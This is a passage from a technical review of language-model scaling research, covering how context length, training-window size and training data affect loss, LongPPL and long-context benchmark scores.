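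The models scored between 29.9 and 56.4 at 32,000 tokens on HELMET, a benchmark that includes retrieval, question answering and learning from examples. Loss at the end of pretraining accounted for 29% of the variation in these scores, and loss at the end of the long-context stage for only 6%. The number of unfavorable design choices accounted for 67%. LongPPL, unlike these two losses, correlated closely with both HELMET and RULER scores. This supports Fang and colleagues' result, and here tokenizers can't explain the correlation.

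The two controlled studies probably disagree because the models differed more in one than in the other. Lu and colleagues included methods that often failed badly at long context, and such failures are easy to detect with perplexity. Bertsch and colleagues' models were so similar before the long-context stage that their average results on short benchmarks all fell between about 0.67 and 0.70 bits per byte. *Giraffe* (2023) found both patterns in one set of experiments. Perplexity rose sharply once the text was too long for a model to handle, but within the usable range it was less sensitive than a retrieval test and ranked the models differently.

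### Fitting task scores directly

Montgomery and colleagues fitted task scores directly to training compute and prompt length, rather than to loss. Their Llama 2 models cover only a twofold range of compute, so they also tested the fit on five other models, whose compute spans an 83-fold range (the paper describes this as three orders of magnitude). The table gives the actual score minus the predicted score, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

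| Model | Training compute (operations) | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 × 10^22 | +0.066 | +0.260 | +0.059 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.8 × 10^22 | +0.057 | +0.008 | −0.057 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0 × 10^23 | +0.069 | +0.051 | +0.017 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 × 10^23 | −0.002 | −0.031 | −0.025 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.0 × 10^24 | +0.024 | −0.099 | −0.054 |

The mean absolute error is 0.044 for arithmetic, 0.090 for common sense and 0.042 for translation, about two to six times the error on the models used for fitting. The fit is most accurate for Llama 2 70B, which is from the same family as those models. This suggests that some of the error comes from differences in data and design that a single compute figure can't capture.

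Adding more solved examples to these prompts helps little once a few have shown the format and the kind of answer wanted. This levelling-off is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would find a fact in a long report.

Longer prompts can also lower a model's score. On RULER, Montgomery and colleagues' 7B model with a 128,000-token window scored 0.78 on prompts of 4,000 tokens, 0.44 at 32,000 and 0.13 at 128,000. Loss can still keep falling with context length, because the extra context in a loss curve is earlier text from the same document, which often helps, while much of the extra text in a retrieval test is irrelevant and makes the answer harder to find.

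### Loss and LongPPL in hybrid models

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* compared how ordinary loss and LongPPL scale with model size and training data. It tested a standard transformer and six hybrids in which every other layer uses a more efficient substitute for full attention. Three hybrids used sliding windows, which limit a layer's attention to the latest 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, and three used recurrent layers. The researchers trained models of 15 to 104 million parameters on 16,000-token sequences, fitted separate curves to each design, and extended them to 477 million parameters.

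Ordinary loss was almost the same for every design at every amount of training data. The logarithm of LongPPL, which is the average loss on the selected tokens, differed widely between designs when training was short, and the 2,048-token sliding window did worst. These differences shrank with more training. So the two measures scale differently. The design of the more efficient layers hardly affects ordinary loss, but it strongly affects how much training a model needs before it can use distant text.

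A longer sliding window slows this down, the researchers suggest, because a 2,048-token window already supplies most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so the loss falls less when the full-attention layers learn to retrieve distant text. Consistent with this, attention heads specialized in retrieval formed later in models with longer sliding windows. In trained hybrids, limiting the full-attention layers to about 2,048 tokens sharply raised the loss on the selected tokens, while limiting the other layers in the same way made little difference.

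The researchers measured ordinary loss on C4 web pages but LongPPL on government reports, so some of the contrast could come from the length and type of text rather than the choice of tokens. They checked the curves at 477 million parameters for only two of the seven designs, so the eventual convergence is partly an extrapolation.

Qiao and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same reports for both groups of tokens. They continued training a model with 821 million non-embedding parameters on about 100 billion tokens of long sequences. For comparison, they tracked perplexity on tokens that the reference model predicts better without distant text. LongPPL improved 3.35 times as fast as this control near the start of the run and 2.22 times as fast at the end. General improvement in prediction therefore can't account for most of the fall in LongPPL.

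Even so, the gains on RULER were uneven. Accuracy on one task with several simultaneous queries rose from 19% to 45%, but accuracy on the easiest retrieval task was at its maximum throughout, and accuracy on the hardest stayed near zero. LongPPL can therefore fall steadily while performance improves greatly on some tasks and not at all on others.

### What average loss can measure

Average loss weights each kind of prediction by how often it occurs in ordinary text, which is appropriate for measuring how predictable text becomes with more context. But someone who gives a model a 300-page contract will probably ask about the few passages that matter to them, and every important token in the answer may depend on text much earlier in the contract. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) therefore chose the training methods in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* by performance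 on a broad set of long tasks, not by perplexity.

That the loss curve flattens after a few thousand tokens therefore means that most predictions need little distant text, though that text may still be valuable to a user. A slight further decline doesn't prove that a model can find what it needs, since many small improvements could produce the same decline. A sharp rise in loss is easier to interpret, because it usually means that the model can't handle the length at all.

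The choice of tokens can reverse the comparison between context and model size. On the tokens that LongPPL selects, hiding the distant text raises the reference model's loss by more than 2 nats per token, while ten times the parameters would lower loss by only the 0.33 nats estimated earlier from Qiao and colleagues' law. The selection guarantees that the first figure is large, so it doesn't describe typical text. But answering a question about page 1 of a contract depends on such tokens, and a larger model that can't see page 1 would still lack the information needed to answer.

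## Can training on longer windows raise the loss?

It can, at least in models with up to a billion parameters. Among otherwise identical models trained on windows of different lengths, those with the longest windows often predict worse than those with shorter ones.

The curves in earlier sections mostly come from giving one trained model different amounts of context, so the weights are the same at every point. When the training window varies, each point comes from a different model, and the window affects both what the model learns and how much context it can use.

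The results also depend on how much text each model sees during evaluation. If each model sees as much text as its own window allows, its loss reflects both the benefit of the extra text and any harm from training on long windows. Testing all the models on the same short stretch of text isolates the effects of training. A model that does worse on short text could still do better on long documents.

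### Why a longer window is harder to learn from

Training on longer windows can raise the loss. A model's loss is the sum of the model's error and H(c), the entropy of the next token given the previous c tokens. H(c) doesn't rise with c, but the error can, because the model has to learn which of thousands of earlier tokens matter and has limited training text to learn from.

Shi and colleagues explain the growing error geometrically. They treat each stretch of context as a point in the space of a model's internal vectors, and assume that predictions are better near points the model met in training. With D training examples spread over a space of d dimensions, the distance to the nearest example shrinks roughly as D^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes four times as much data in two dimensions and about a thousand times as much in ten. If longer contexts fill more dimensions, extra data reduces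 the error more slowly:

error = C₀ + A(c)/D^(α(c)), where α(c) falls as c grows

The best window is the one at which another doubling would raise the error by as much as it lowers H(c). Because the context curve is so flat at long range, small errors can change the best window a lot. For example, suppose H(c) follows the Llama 2 Long 7B fit and each doubling of the training window adds 0.045 nats of error. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens lowers H(c) by 0.051 nats, more than the added error, but going on to 4,096 lowers it by only 0.037, so the best window is 2,048 tokens. If more data halved the added error to 0.0225 nats, the best window would be 8,192 tokens. If the window can take any length, halving the added error with a context exponent of 0.45 makes the best window about 2^(1/0.45), or 4.7, times as long.

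Shi and colleagues tested several of their assumptions. On web text, the loss of Llama 3.1 models followed a power law with a floor as visible context grew. In three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, loss also fell almost linearly as the spread of the final-layer vectors increased, with correlations between −0.989 and −0.997. For one of these models, Shi and colleagues left out three short-context points. The number of dimensions the vectors occupied also rose with context. But none of these tests measures how α changes with the training window, and the assumption about that change is what makes the error grow with c.

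### Small models on web text

Shi and colleagues trained six-layer GPT-2 models on 200 to 750 million tokens. For each amount of data, validation loss reached a minimum at some window length and rose beyond it. The best window grew with the amount of data. They used only web pages longer than the longest training window, so the extra context always came from the same page.

But the larger datasets also had longer training runs. Shi and colleagues made roughly one update to the weights per 100,000 tokens, or about 2,000 updates for the smallest dataset and 7,500 for the largest. The first 1,000 updates were warmup, which is half of the shortest run. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model learns short-range patterns first and longer-range ones only later in training, so short runs may favor short windows. However, Shi and colleagues report training until the validation loss rose, which makes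 it less likely that the long-window models stopped too early. Repeating the experiment with a fixed number of updates would still be useful.

The same pattern appeared on artificial data, where simple networks had to compute the exclusive-or of two bits out of more than 500. Most tasks needed only the first 100 or so bits, so the rest were mostly a distraction. For most amounts of training data, the loss was lowest when the network received only part of the input, and the best input length grew with the amount of data.

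The best window depends on the architecture and the task, not only on the amount of data. Salhan, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?*, trained models with 125 million parameters on only 100 million words, with fixed compute budgets. Longer sequences were often better even at this scale, but the best length differed between a transformer and Mamba. It also differed between tasks. Short sequences were enough for tests of grammar, while longer ones helped with analogies between word forms.

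### Overfitting

One way a longer window can raise the error is by giving the model more details of the training text to memorize. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, analyze this for sequences in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones. They prove that the average gap between test loss and training loss is at most

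(2B(1 + 2c) + ln V) · √(τ·I/(2D))

where B limits the size of the scores the model gives to tokens, V is the vocabulary size and D is the number of training tokens. The constant τ measures how slowly the sequence forgets its past, and I measures how much the trained model depends on its particular training data.

The factor c appears because each token belongs to the context of up to c later predictions, so changing one token can affect the loss on all of them. With B = 10 and a vocabulary of 8,000, lengthening the context from 2 to 128 tokens makes the first factor 47 times as large. The bound is only an upper limit, so its growth doesn't prove that the actual gap grows. The paper also derives a bound without the factor c, in which τ describes how quickly the influence of earlier tokens on whole stretches of c tokens fades.

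In experiments by Kavian and colleagues, the measured gap between training and test loss grew with longer windows, but test loss mostly improved anyway. They trained a six-layer transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with windows from 2 to 128 tokens. Test loss fell over most of the range and then leveled off, while training loss fell faster. On hourly readings from an electrical transformer, test loss fell from about 0.82 with two readings of context to 0.73 with about 32, then rose slightly. The gap widened from about 0.07 to 0.17. A separate analysis found that readings more than about 24 hours old didn't significantly improve predictions, so extending the window past that point added little useful information and gave the model more to overfit.

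Overfitting is probably a minor problem for models trained on most of their text only once. It matters more in small experiments that repeat their data.

### Less practice with short context

Training on long windows can also make a model worse at predicting from short context. Kaplan and colleagues found that models trained on 8-token windows beat their largest 1,024-token models on the earliest tokens. They attributed this to the small-window models using all their capacity on short contexts, and also took this as a sign that much larger models could still improve on long contexts.

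The amount of training on short contexts may matter as much as model capacity. In a 1,024-token window, fewer than 1% of predictions have fewer than eight tokens of context, while in an 8-token window all of them do. For the same amount of text, a model with the 8-token window therefore trains on 128 times as many of these predictions.

In *SkyLadder*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect over a wider range. They trained models with 120 million, 360 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, with windows from 512 to 16,384 tokens. To compare the models fairly, they measured perplexity with at most 512 tokens visible. Models trained with shorter windows always had lower perplexity, and at 1 billion parameters they also had higher average scores on nine standard benchmarks.

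This result shows that at 1 billion parameters, training on long windows still makes predictions from short context worse. In a 16,384-token window, only about 3% of predictions have fewer than 512 tokens before them. The model never uses more than 512 tokens in this test, so the result doesn't show that a 16,384-token window is worse for long documents.

Zhu and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the advantage of shorter windows. Shorter windows were still better when the researchers removed the position encoding, so the advantage doesn't come from training the encoding on nearby positions. They were also still better when the researchers packed related documents together or blocked attention between documents. Blocking attention gave the lowest perplexity at every window length. With an 8,192-token window, it left fewer than 1% of contexts at full length, and Zhu and colleagues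 suspect it works partly by making most contexts shorter.

### Long books and short tests

Most web pages are too short to fill a long window, so *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* tested the question on books. The researchers trained models with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, in four passes over a 2.5-billion-token collection from Project Gutenberg. They compared seven window lengths from 512 to 32,768 tokens, kept the number of tokens per update the same, and ran each setup with three to five random seeds. Every book had at least 65,536 tokens, so even the longest window usually held continuous text from one book.

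On a group of language-modeling tests, loss was lowest with a training window of about 8,192 tokens and rose with longer windows. Accuracy peaked at about 2,048 tokens on multiple-choice questions and on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Performance began to decline at about the same window lengths for all four model sizes. At 259 million parameters, the pattern was the same with three different position encodings.

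However, all the test texts were short. The last column of this table, calculated from the other two, shows the share of training predictions that had less context than the average length of the test texts.

| Test | Average length (tokens) | Best training window | Training predictions with less context than this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (news) | 28 | 512 | 5.5% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 65 | 2,048 | 3.2% |
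| LAMBADA (passages needing broad context) | 88 | 2,048 | 4.3% |
| SuperGLUE | 135 | 2,048 | 6.6% |
| WikiSPAN (Wikipedia) | 504 | 8,192 | 6.2% |

The best window is 15 to 32 times the average length of the test examples, which the researchers suggest as a rough rule. This fits the idea that models need training on the amount of context they will have in the test. With a 32,768-token window, fewer than 0.1% of training predictions would have less than 28 tokens of context. But the rule is based on five results, and the researchers only tried windows that differed by factors of two. The best window for Penn Treebank was also the shortest they tried, so a shorter one might have done better.

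Longer windows helped at first, and lack of practice can't explain why. About 95% of the WikiSPAN texts have fewer than 800 tokens, so almost all of them already fit in a 1,024-token window, yet the loss was lower with an 8,192-token window. The models must have learned something from long stretches of continuous text that also helped on short texts.

The experiment shows that training on long windows can make a model worse on short texts. It doesn't show that long windows raise the loss on long texts, because it didn't measure loss on long held-out books with the full window visible.

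The researchers gave each model the same number of training tokens rather than the same compute. Training the 259-million-parameter model took 28 GPU-hours with a 512-token window, 41 with 8,192 and 83 with 32,768. In 83 GPU-hours, the 512-token model could have trained on about three times as much text. Matching compute would probably have made the longest windows look even worse.

### Does context replace knowledge in the weights?

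*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* offers another explanation for the decline: a model trained on long windows has less need to store knowledge in its weights. If page 1 of a book explains that whales are mammals, a model with page 1 in its window can predict a later mention of the fact without having learned it. In a test with a short window, the explanation is missing and the model has no stored knowledge to use instead.

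A model with a longer window can always ignore the extra text, so the minimum information its weights need to reach a given loss can't increase as the window grows. This proof doesn't show that training produces models that store less.

The researchers tested this more directly by fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions. Each question came with eight very short documents, typically 170 to 200 tokens in total, and the researchers varied how many were about the right subject. For the 14-billion-parameter model, training with eight relevant documents instead of none had these effects on accuracy:

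| Documents shown in the test | Trained with irrelevant documents | Trained with relevant documents |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the right answer | 86.3% | 89.8% |
| None | 64.7% | 58.4% |
| Supporting a wrong answer | 43.0% | 28.5% |

Models trained with relevant documents relied on them more and did worse without them. They still scored 3.7 to 7.5 points lower across the five model sizes when given eight irrelevant documents instead, so the unfamiliarity of a test without documents doesn't fully explain the worse results.

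These results are good evidence that helpful context can reduce what a model learns, but the setup makes the effect unusually easy to produce. Another language model wrote the relevant documents to support the correct answers. The earlier pages of a novel rarely help this much in predicting the next word.

In a control experiment with the books, the researchers filled the long windows with unrelated 512-token pieces from different books, separated by a special token, and trained the two smallest models on them. The loss stayed within 0.07 nats of its value at 512 tokens and showed neither the initial improvement nor the later rise. In ordinary text, both effects therefore seem to require long stretches of related text. Neither the number of sequences per update nor the repetition of data can explain them, since the control kept both the same.

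The control doesn't separate the two explanations for the later rise. After each separator, the model had almost no relevant context, so it trained often on short context and also had less to look up. A band of 0.07 nats is also fairly wide. It corresponds to about 7% in perplexity and exceeds the gain from extending Llama 2 Long 7B's context from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens.

An experiment could tell the explanations apart by keeping the long, continuous windows but hiding all except the last few tokens for a fixed share of predictions. If the decline disappeared, the likely cause would be too little training on short contexts. If the models still did worse on facts than on grammar, they would probably have stored less knowledge.

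### Lengthening the window during training

If short windows are better for learning local patterns and long ones are necessary for learning to use distant text, a developer can start with short windows and lengthen them, which also saves compute. *Shortformer* found that models trained on 256-token sequences ran twice as fast as those trained on 3,072-token ones, and that even shorter sequences added little speed.

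The schedule that Zhu and colleagues propose lengthens the window steadily:

window at step t = the smaller of the final window and (starting window + t/8), rounded down

In the main setup, the window grows from 32 tokens to 8,192 over about 64 billion of the 100 billion training tokens. The average window over the whole run is about two thirds of the final one. The data and the length of the packed sequences stay the same. A mask divides each sequence into blocks of the current window length, so each token can attend only to earlier tokens in its own block.

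Zhu and colleagues trained models with a window that started short and grew to full length. Compared with using the full window throughout, this raised scores on standard benchmarks by up to 3.7% and sped up training by up to 22%. The models also did as well or better on long-context tasks. The tests covered 1-billion-parameter models with windows of up to 32,000 tokens and 3-billion-parameter models with windows of 8,000. Since both groups of models finished with the same window, at least part of the harm from long windows comes from using them too early.

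Most developers of large models use a simpler schedule, with short sequences for nearly all of training and long ones at the end. Xiong and colleagues found this about as effective as using long sequences from the start, and more efficient.

### Does the penalty survive in larger models?

No controlled comparison of training windows seems to exist at the scale of today's largest models. By Shi and colleagues' account, the best window should be much longer at that scale, partly because the datasets are so much larger. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 2,700 times Shi and colleagues' largest dataset, and Llama 2 is itself small by current standards. Larger models should also favor longer windows because they approximate long-range patterns better, but in the book experiments, going from 20 million to 750 million parameters made no clear difference to the best window.

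The closest evidence comes from benchmark scores of released models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* compared short-window and long-window versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 (3.8 and 14 billion parameters) and of OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion). The long-window versions, with windows of 128,000 tokens for Phi-3 and 65,000 for OLMo 3, scored significantly lower in 20 of 23 comparisons on standard benchmarks with short questions. At each size, the two OLMo 3 versions are the same model before and after its final stage of training, which used long sequences.

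Xiong and colleagues found the opposite with Llama 2 Long. At all four model sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, average scores rose in each of five categories of short tasks. The 70B model went from 35.2 to 41.3 in mathematics and from 68.9 to 71.7 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But these models had trained on 400 billion more tokens than the originals, and Xiong and colleagues credit the gains to the additional compute and to knowledge in the new data. The benefit of this extra training could have outweighed a penalty from the longer windows. To find out, they would have needed to train another copy of Llama 2 on the same 400 billion tokens in 4,096-token sequences.

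A penalty on short tasks can therefore persist in models with up to 32 billion parameters, but enough good training data seems able to offset it. None of these comparisons shows that long training windows raise a large model's loss on long documents. Developers also have little reason to risk the penalty by using long windows for most of a training run, since the 128,000-token versions of Llama 2 7B mentioned earlier needed long sequences for less than 0.2% of their training tokens.

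## Does more training data help by extending the context a model can use?

More training data seems to extend the context that small models can use when they are trained on small collections of text. Shi and colleagues found that the best training window grows with the amount of training text. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart (2026) argue that a small dataset reveals only the links between nearby words, while more data reveals weaker links across longer distances. Their explanation also predicts how fast loss falls with more data. This prediction held on two collections of text, but only for contexts of up to a few tens of tokens.

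### From correlations to a data exponent

Suppose "ferry" comes 20 tokens after "harbour" in 1,100 of every million pairs of tokens that far apart, when chance would give 1,000. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, we'd expect a count of 11 instead of 10, but the count would vary by about 3 from sample to sample, too much to detect the link. In a million pairs, the difference is 100 and the random variation is only about 32. The random error in an estimated frequency shrinks as D^(−1/2), where D is the amount of data, so a link half as strong takes four times as much data to detect.

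The theory turns this into a scaling law in four steps:

1. For tokens c apart, the researchers tabulate how far the frequency of each pair departs from chance. The strength of the main pattern in this table (its largest singular value) falls with distance as c^(−r).
2. Training data reveals the pattern only if it is stronger than the noise, which is proportional to D^(−1/2). Setting the two equal gives the longest usable distance, or horizon, which grows as D^(1/(2r)).
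3. Context beyond the horizon doesn't help the model. If the window is much longer than the horizon, almost every prediction has more context than the model can use, so the average loss is at best about H(c) at the horizon.
4. H(c) approaches the entropy rate as c^(−b), as in the relaxed form of Hilberg's hypothesis. Substituting the horizon for c gives

loss − entropy rate ∝ D^(−b/(2r))

The data exponent is therefore b/(2r). It rises with b, because each extension of the horizon then removes a larger share of the excess loss, and falls with r, because each extension then takes more data.

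On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, b is 0.325 and r is 0.88. Ten times the data extends the horizon by a factor of 10^(1/1.76), or about 3.7, and multiplies the excess loss by 3.7^(−0.325), or about 0.65. A model with a horizon of 10 tokens and an excess loss of 1 nat would reach 37 tokens and 0.65 nats with ten times the data, and 137 tokens and 0.43 nats with a hundred times. Halving the excess loss takes about 43 times the data.

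A model also makes avoidable errors when it uses context within its horizon. Suppose that these errors shrink as D^(−δ) once a given distance becomes usable. If δ is larger than b/(2r), the errors come mostly from the most recently added distances, and their total falls at the same rate as the rest of the excess loss. If δ is smaller, the loss falls only as D^(−δ), and the statistics of the text no longer determine the exponent. The theory therefore depends on models learning quickly from context once it becomes usable.

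### Tests on stories and Wikipedia

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues tested the prediction on TinyStories and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained GPT-2-style models with about 98 million parameters on subsets of each, and tried models with up to 600 million on WikiText to check that size wasn't limiting the loss. They trained for up to 20 passes through each subset, tuning the number for the lowest loss on held-out text, so D counts distinct tokens.

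They measured r by counting pairs of tokens. To measure b, they needed H(c). At short context, the models' loss at each position approached a limit as the training data grew, and they used this limit as their estimate of H(c). Three transformer designs, Mamba, and a program that looks up matching sequences in the training text gave consistent curves, so b probably describes the text, at least for the first few tokens of context.

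| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Context exponent b | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent r | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured on the five smallest datasets (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured on all datasets (95% interval) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The theory correctly predicts the faster decline on TinyStories, and all the measured intervals overlap with its predictions. None of its constants were adjusted to fit the learning curves. The WikiText test is less demanding because the uncertainty in r allows a wide range of exponents. On TinyStories, the measured exponent falls as larger datasets are included in the fit, possibly because the horizon is approaching the end of the training window or because the loss is approaching a floor.

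The theory also predicts the loss at each position. On TinyStories, a model should need 8^1.76, or about 39, times as much data to reach the same stage of learning with 16 tokens of context as with 2, and its loss at that stage should be about half as high. Dividing the data by 39 and doubling the loss should therefore place the learning curve for 16 tokens on the one for 2 tokens. More generally, plotting loss · c^b against D/c^(2r) should merge the curves for all positions into one.

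The GPT-2-style models' curves merged on both collections. They matched visibly less well when the researchers moved r outside its margin of error, or b outside 0.31 to 0.34 on TinyStories and 0.23 to 0.30 on WikiText. Checking whether the curves merge is a more detailed test than the average exponent, though the researchers judged the match by eye.

A Llama-style model trained on TinyStories was an exception. Its curves merged best with r between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the 0.88 measured from the text. With r at 0.65, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, but the model's average loss was still compatible with 0.185. The same r should fit both the curves and the average loss, so the theory doesn't fully describe how this model learned.

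### How far does the result extend?

The researchers fitted b to the total loss, without subtracting a floor, using the first 16 tokens of context on TinyStories and only the first three points of the curve on WikiText. Fitting the Llama 2 Long 7B curve the same way, between 1 and 16 tokens, would lower its exponent from 0.45 to 0.27, about the same as the WikiText value.

The test is still reasonably fair, because the researchers also left the floor out when they measured the data exponent. Both exponents, 0.185 and 0.141, describe how steeply total loss falls over a similar range of horizons, but neither is safe to extrapolate. If H(c) followed the Llama curve and r stayed near 0.9, total loss at a horizon of 1,000 tokens would fall only as about D^(−0.03), while loss above the floor would fall as about D^(−0.25).

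Even with the largest datasets, the horizon reached only a few tens of tokens. Extending it from 30 tokens to 4,000 would take about 10,000 times as much text, based on the WikiText constants. WikiText-103 has roughly 100 million words, so that would be on the order of a trillion tokens, which is plausible for a modern model. But this extrapolation may not hold, because correlations on WikiText follow a different trend beyond about 32 tokens, and the fit for r excludes those distances.

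The theory may need a different bottleneck at long range in web text. Scheibner and colleagues found that the mutual information between characters in C4 falls only as d^(−0.12) at long distances. When mutual information is weak, it is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation, so the data needed to detect the correlation is roughly inversely proportional to the mutual information. A model that could detect correlations across 1,000 characters would therefore need only about 1.3 times as much data to detect them across 10,000. If this also holds for tokens, a model that can detect moderately distant correlations should easily learn to detect more distant ones. Yet the model that Scheibner and colleagues trained improved only slowly at long context, which suggests that learning to use the correlations was harder than detecting them.

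Correlations between pairs of tokens can also miss useful context. In Shi and colleagues' exclusive-or tasks, neither of the two relevant bits correlates with the answer on its own, but together they determine it. An induction head can likewise complete a name that appeared much earlier in the text, even if that name never occurred in training. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues report that convolutional networks can learn some artificial hierarchical languages from less data than the theory would require, but they don't know whether any network design could do the same with natural language.

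The direct evidence for fast learning within the horizon comes from a GPT-2-style model trained on TinyStories, with contexts of up to 12 tokens. For each context length, the researchers used only datasets at least ten times larger than the theory requires to make that length usable. They subtracted a separate floor from the loss at each length, and the remaining loss always fell faster than D^(−0.185). However, subtracting a floor tends to raise the exponent, and the prediction they compared it with used a b fitted without one. Using a floor in both would narrow the margin.

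Nakaishi (2026) points out in a slide presentation, *SNLP2026 中石 発表スライド*, that the theory's two main premises remain unexplained: that language models learn structure quickly once the correlations are visible, and that the statistics of language follow power laws.

### Do models learn nearby patterns first?

Models generally learn in the order the theory predicts. Kaplan and colleagues and Scheibner and colleagues both found that the models they tracked learned short-range patterns first.

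However, a model in an ordinary training run receives new text and more weight updates at the same time. It could learn nearby patterns first because they are stronger and produce larger updates, even if its data already contained enough evidence for the distant ones. The experiments on TinyStories and WikiText better separate the effects of new text and extra updates because they used the number of passes that gave the lowest loss for each dataset. New text still lowered the loss, which more training on the same text could not have done.

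The horizon may not always grow smoothly with more data. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the gain from extending context from 50 to 500 tokens more than doubled as induction heads formed, while the training data only doubled. With the TinyStories exponent, doubling the data should extend a 50-token horizon to only about 74 tokens. Learning a general rule for copying can apparently extend the useful context much faster than gradually detecting weaker correlations. This is one reason a law tested on a few tens of tokens may not hold at hundreds.

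### Could data help for other reasons?

Loss can follow a power law in the amount of training data even when longer context doesn't help. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random walks, in which each token is a point in a network and the next token is a randomly chosen neighbor. They connected about 8,000 points at random with 50,000 links, so neither the frequencies of the points nor the transitions between them followed a power law. The next point depends only on the current one, so H(c) stops falling after one token.

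The loss above the floor nevertheless fell as a power law, with average exponents of 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters. For data, the average squared error of the power-law fits was about 24 times smaller than that of exponential fits. The transformers' excess loss fell more slowly with data than it would have from counting transitions, which gives an excess loss proportional to 1/D.

Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data gradually more like language. They first used text from a bigram model, which generates each token from only the one before it, then text generated by small transformers, and finally real web pages. The two-layer models in this table all had 50 tokens of context and were trained with the same method.

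| Training text | Approximate floor (nats per token) | Data exponent | Parameter exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 5.40 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| One-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Web pages | 3.18 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The data exponent is highest for the bigram text, where context beyond one token is useless, so a power law in data is not by itself evidence that the usable context is growing. Evidence for the horizon theory has to come from its specific exponents and from the merging of the curves.

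The bigram result also gives some support to the theory's assumption about fast learning. With bigram text, all the avoidable loss comes from poor use of a single visible token, and this loss falls as D^(−0.55). That is much faster than the decline predicted for the growing horizon, which has an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19. The comparison is only suggestive, because real context is harder to use than a single token.

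Training on web pages with 100 tokens of context and a more standard method gave a data exponent of 0.51 and a parameter exponent of 0.35. The parameter exponent is about the same as in the refitted Chinchilla formula, so that part of the scaling law doesn't seem to require deep models or long contexts. But this doesn't rule out that more data extends the context a model can use, because the fitted loss floor would include any loss that more than 100 tokens of context could remove.

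### Skills with unequal frequencies

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats knowledge as a long list of separate skills, such as recalling a fact or doing a sum. A few skills are useful all the time, but most are useful very rarely. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+s)), a model that has learned the n most common skills has an excess loss proportional to n^(−s).

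If each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the rarest skill a model can learn from D tokens has a rank proportional to D^(1/(1+s)). The data exponent is therefore s/(1+s). If every skill also uses the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the parameter count, N, and the parameter exponent is s. More data helps here by supplying examples of rarer skills, whether or not they involve distant text.

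In an artificial test with 500 tasks of unequal frequency, small networks learned individual tasks abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. This pattern is less clear in language models, where the loss on most tokens falls gradually across several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest this is because each prediction depends on many skills.

The relation between the parameter and data exponents is a harder test of the model, which underestimates the data exponent. The refitted Chinchilla parameter exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the measured data exponent is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the model predicts parameter exponents well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.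 Learning a skill may therefore not take a fixed number of examples.

We can also combine the two theories by treating the use of each additional token of context as a skill. The benefit of the c-th token is proportional to c^(−(1+b)). If the data needed to learn each skill were inversely proportional to its benefit, the data exponent would be b/(1+b), or 0.25 on TinyStories and 0.21 on WikiText. Both are clearly higher than the measured exponents, which b/(2r) matches. So the benefit of distant tokens isn't enough to predict how quickly models learn to use them, and measuring correlations separately improves the prediction.

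In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2026) tries to derive scaling laws from the unequal frequencies of words. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) study grammars that combine unequal frequencies with nested structure.

### Early and late training

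In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore argue that the data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 describe only early training, and that loss later falls with an exponent of about 1/3. They attribute this to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As predictions become more certain, changes to the scores have less effect, and learning slows in a way that barely depends on the text. In fits to four models from the open Pythia series, the exponent for training time was between 0.31 and 0.37.

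In their account, more data helps mainly because it allows more training steps. That may well be true of single-pass training, but it can't explain why new text lowered the loss on TinyStories and WikiText after more passes through the old text had stopped helping.

The treatment of the floor could also explain part of the gap. Liu and Gore compare exponents fitted without a floor (0.14 to 0.19) with exponents fitted above a floor (0.28 to 0.37). With the context exponents of Llama 2 Long and the WikiText value of r, b/(2r) would be between 0.24 and 0.27. The theories may therefore disagree less than they first appear to, although these numbers come from different texts and tokenizers.

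### What about parameters?

The horizon theory makes no prediction about model size, because it assumes that the model is always large enough. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models had lower loss at every position except the first, including those with very little context. Larger models evidently gain a lot by making better predictions from nearby text, so supposing that they have longer horizons would not fully explain their advantage.

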